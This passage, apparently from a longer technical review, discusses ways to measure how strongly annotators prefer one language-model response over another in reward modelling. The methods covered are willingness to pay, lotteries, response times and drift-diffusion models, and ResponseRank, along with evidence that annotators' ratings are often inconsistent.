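Using dollar amounts to compare how strongly people prefer a response also works only if an extra dollar is always worth the same. If one annotator would pay $1 and $3 for two improvements and a richer one would pay $10 and $30, the difference may come entirely from wealth. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which makes these two annotators' amounts identical. This removes the effect of wealth, but it would also remove a real difference if the second annotator cared ten times as much about both improvements.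 Giving everyone's amounts the same spread is therefore a choice about how much weight each person's preferences get.

Five annotators are too few to show how willingness to pay varies across a population. Each training pair had an amount from only one annotator, and in a small separate check the annotators agreed about 67% of the time. Their pay included a bonus for agreement, which may have encouraged them to guess each other's answers. Some priced improvements in dollars and others relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the data set combines the two.

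### Choices between lotteries

Without using money, lotteries can measure how strongly people prefer one response. Someone who maximizes expected utility and values one improvement at 5 and another at 1 should be indifferent between getting the second for certain and having a 20% chance of the first. A developer could ask people about such choices to check the amounts they state.

The lotteries have to involve different prompts to reveal how much one prompt matters relative to another. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies a similar idea to AI systems that act over time. An agent chooses between lotteries over starting states and plans, as if from behind a "veil of ignorance", and its choices give a cardinal utility function by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. An annotator could likewise choose between two models before knowing which prompt will come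 up.

People don't always maximize expected utility when choosing between lotteries, as the Allais paradox shows, and many would struggle to distinguish a risk of 1 in 500 from a risk of 1 in 5,000. Lotteries also measure each person's preferences in that person's own unit. Whitfill and Slocum leave lottery choices to future work.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary at b in favour of one option or at −b in favour of the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate v, the difference in utility. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting formulas:

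Chance of choosing A = σ(2bv)

Average time = b tanh(bv) / v

Here v is positive if A is better, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with 2b as the annotators' reliability.

Decision times can reveal how strong a preference is even when votes are nearly unanimous. In the train example with β = 50, both groups were almost unanimous, although the phone users' preference was ten times as strong as the large-screen users'. Under the drift-diffusion model, b would be 25 and the large-screen users would take about ten times as long to decide as the phone users. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when rewards are a weighted sum of known features, learning from votes alone becomes exponentially harder as the rewards grow, and that the difficulty grows much more slowly when decision times are included. They tested the method on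 synthetic and partly synthetic data, including comparisons of images.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to estimate the average preference of a group. They derive a weight for each response time, then multiply it by +1 if the person chose A and by −1 if they chose B. The result is an estimate of v that is correct on average, whatever the value of v. Averaging these estimates over people gives the average difference in utility, even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once. Votes alone can't guarantee finding the option with the highest average utility, as Gölz and colleagues showed, but this method finds it with unlimited votes and response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also reports that choices and response times together reveal reward information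 that choices alone do not.

Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same boundary, which they estimate from the data. Someone more cautious needs more evidence before choosing, so they take longer and their preference looks weaker. The model also sets the noise in everyone's evidence to the same level, which fixes the unit of utility. If we multiplied one person's drift, noise and boundary by ten, their choices and response times would stay the same. We therefore can't tell from response times whether one person cares ten times as much as another about everything.

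On real data, the method did slightly better than Bradley–Terry. Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They compared each method's estimated weights on money and delay with an average of weights fitted separately to each person. Their method scored 0.998 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, and Bradley–Terry scored about 0.994.

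Decision time is harder to interpret for chatbot responses because reading a long response takes time that has nothing to do with indecision. Speed may also reflect how easy a difference is to see. An annotator can spot a misspelled word at once but may need several minutes to find a dangerous dose, so the times would make the spelling mistake look more important.

### Ranking strengths within similar groups

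Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank for signals of preference strength, such as response time, that are reliable only among similar comparisons. A person may choose slowly because they read slowly, not because their preference is weak, but if the same person chooses twice as fast on another pair, that preference is probably stronger. ResponseRank divides comparisons into groups, for example one for each annotator, and ranks those in each group by strength. It then trains the reward model to reproduce both the choices and the ranking.

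Take a group of two comparisons. If s₁ is the preferred response's lead in the one with the stronger preference and s₂ is the lead in the other, ResponseRank gives this ranking the probability

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The 1 comes from a dummy comparison with a lead of zero, which always ranks last. The dummy comparison lowers the probability if the model prefers the wrong response. The probability is 0.49 if the stronger preference has a lead of 2 and the weaker one a lead of 1, but it falls to 0.22 if the leads are swapped. The Bradley–Terry probability of the two choices is 0.64 either way. For a group with one comparison, ResponseRank's formula is the same as Bradley–Terry's.

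In synthetic tests where annotators worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's results with 61–83% of the data. A method that estimated gaps directly from annotators' times did worse than Bradley–Terry because it ignored their differences in speed.

Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models on MultiPref, a data set in which 227 people compared language-model responses and four annotators judged each pair. They tried three measures of strength and tested the reward models on RewardBench 2:

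- Ranking pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. It also matched Bradley–Terry's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs.
- Ranking them by whether annotators called their preference "clear" or "slight" added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.
- Response times worked poorly, possibly because annotators also had to fill in categories and reasons for each choice.

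Agreement among four annotators is a rough estimate of the share of people who prefer a response, so it has the same weakness as vote shares. Better accuracy at picking the right response also doesn't show that the score gaps measure how much an improvement matters. Kaufmann and colleagues haven't yet tested the method by training a chatbot with it.

The choice of groups also affects what a developer can learn from a ranking. If each group contains all of one annotator's comparisons, the ranking compares improvements on drug questions with improvements on poems. The developer needs this comparison to find an exchange rate between them, but loses it by grouping by topic instead to remove differences in reading time.

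### Do annotators have a preference to report?

People may give an answer without having a preference. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of survey research on this problem. In a 1964 study, people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. People also sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher when asked to rate both. If this happens with responses from language models, the strength of preference people report could contradict their own votes.

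Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer: those from people with no opinion, those from people who form one on the spot, those that result from a misunderstanding or a faulty question, and those that express genuine preferences. They suggest telling these apart by repeating a question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options and asking several questions about the same value.

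They applied some of these checks to two existing data sets of human ratings on a scale of about 100 points. In the first, PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot. In 20% of these cases, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

The second data set, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points between the two versions, and 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request worded differently.

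Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The choice of annotators therefore matters, but the consistent ones aren't necessarily right. Someone who rates every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, and people who give very high ratings have less room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve reward models.

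All these figures come from ratings of single items, so they are the most direct evidence against rating responses separately. Choosing between two responses may be easier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such choices express stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for it. A Bradley–Terry model can represent that preference, but it can't distinguish this person from one whose choices depend on wording or position. Lambert also notes that the way an interface displays options influences which one people prefer.

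Consistency checks also don't detect when annotators understand a question differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can still answer consistently. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in values, even though a clearer question might have removed it.

Running every check on every item would be expensive, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset. A developer could test reports of preference strength this way by asking annotators to value the same improvements again a week later. If someone says a medical correction is worth fifty spelling corrections the first time and five the second, they would vote the same way both times, but the medical correction's relative value would have fallen by a factor of ten.
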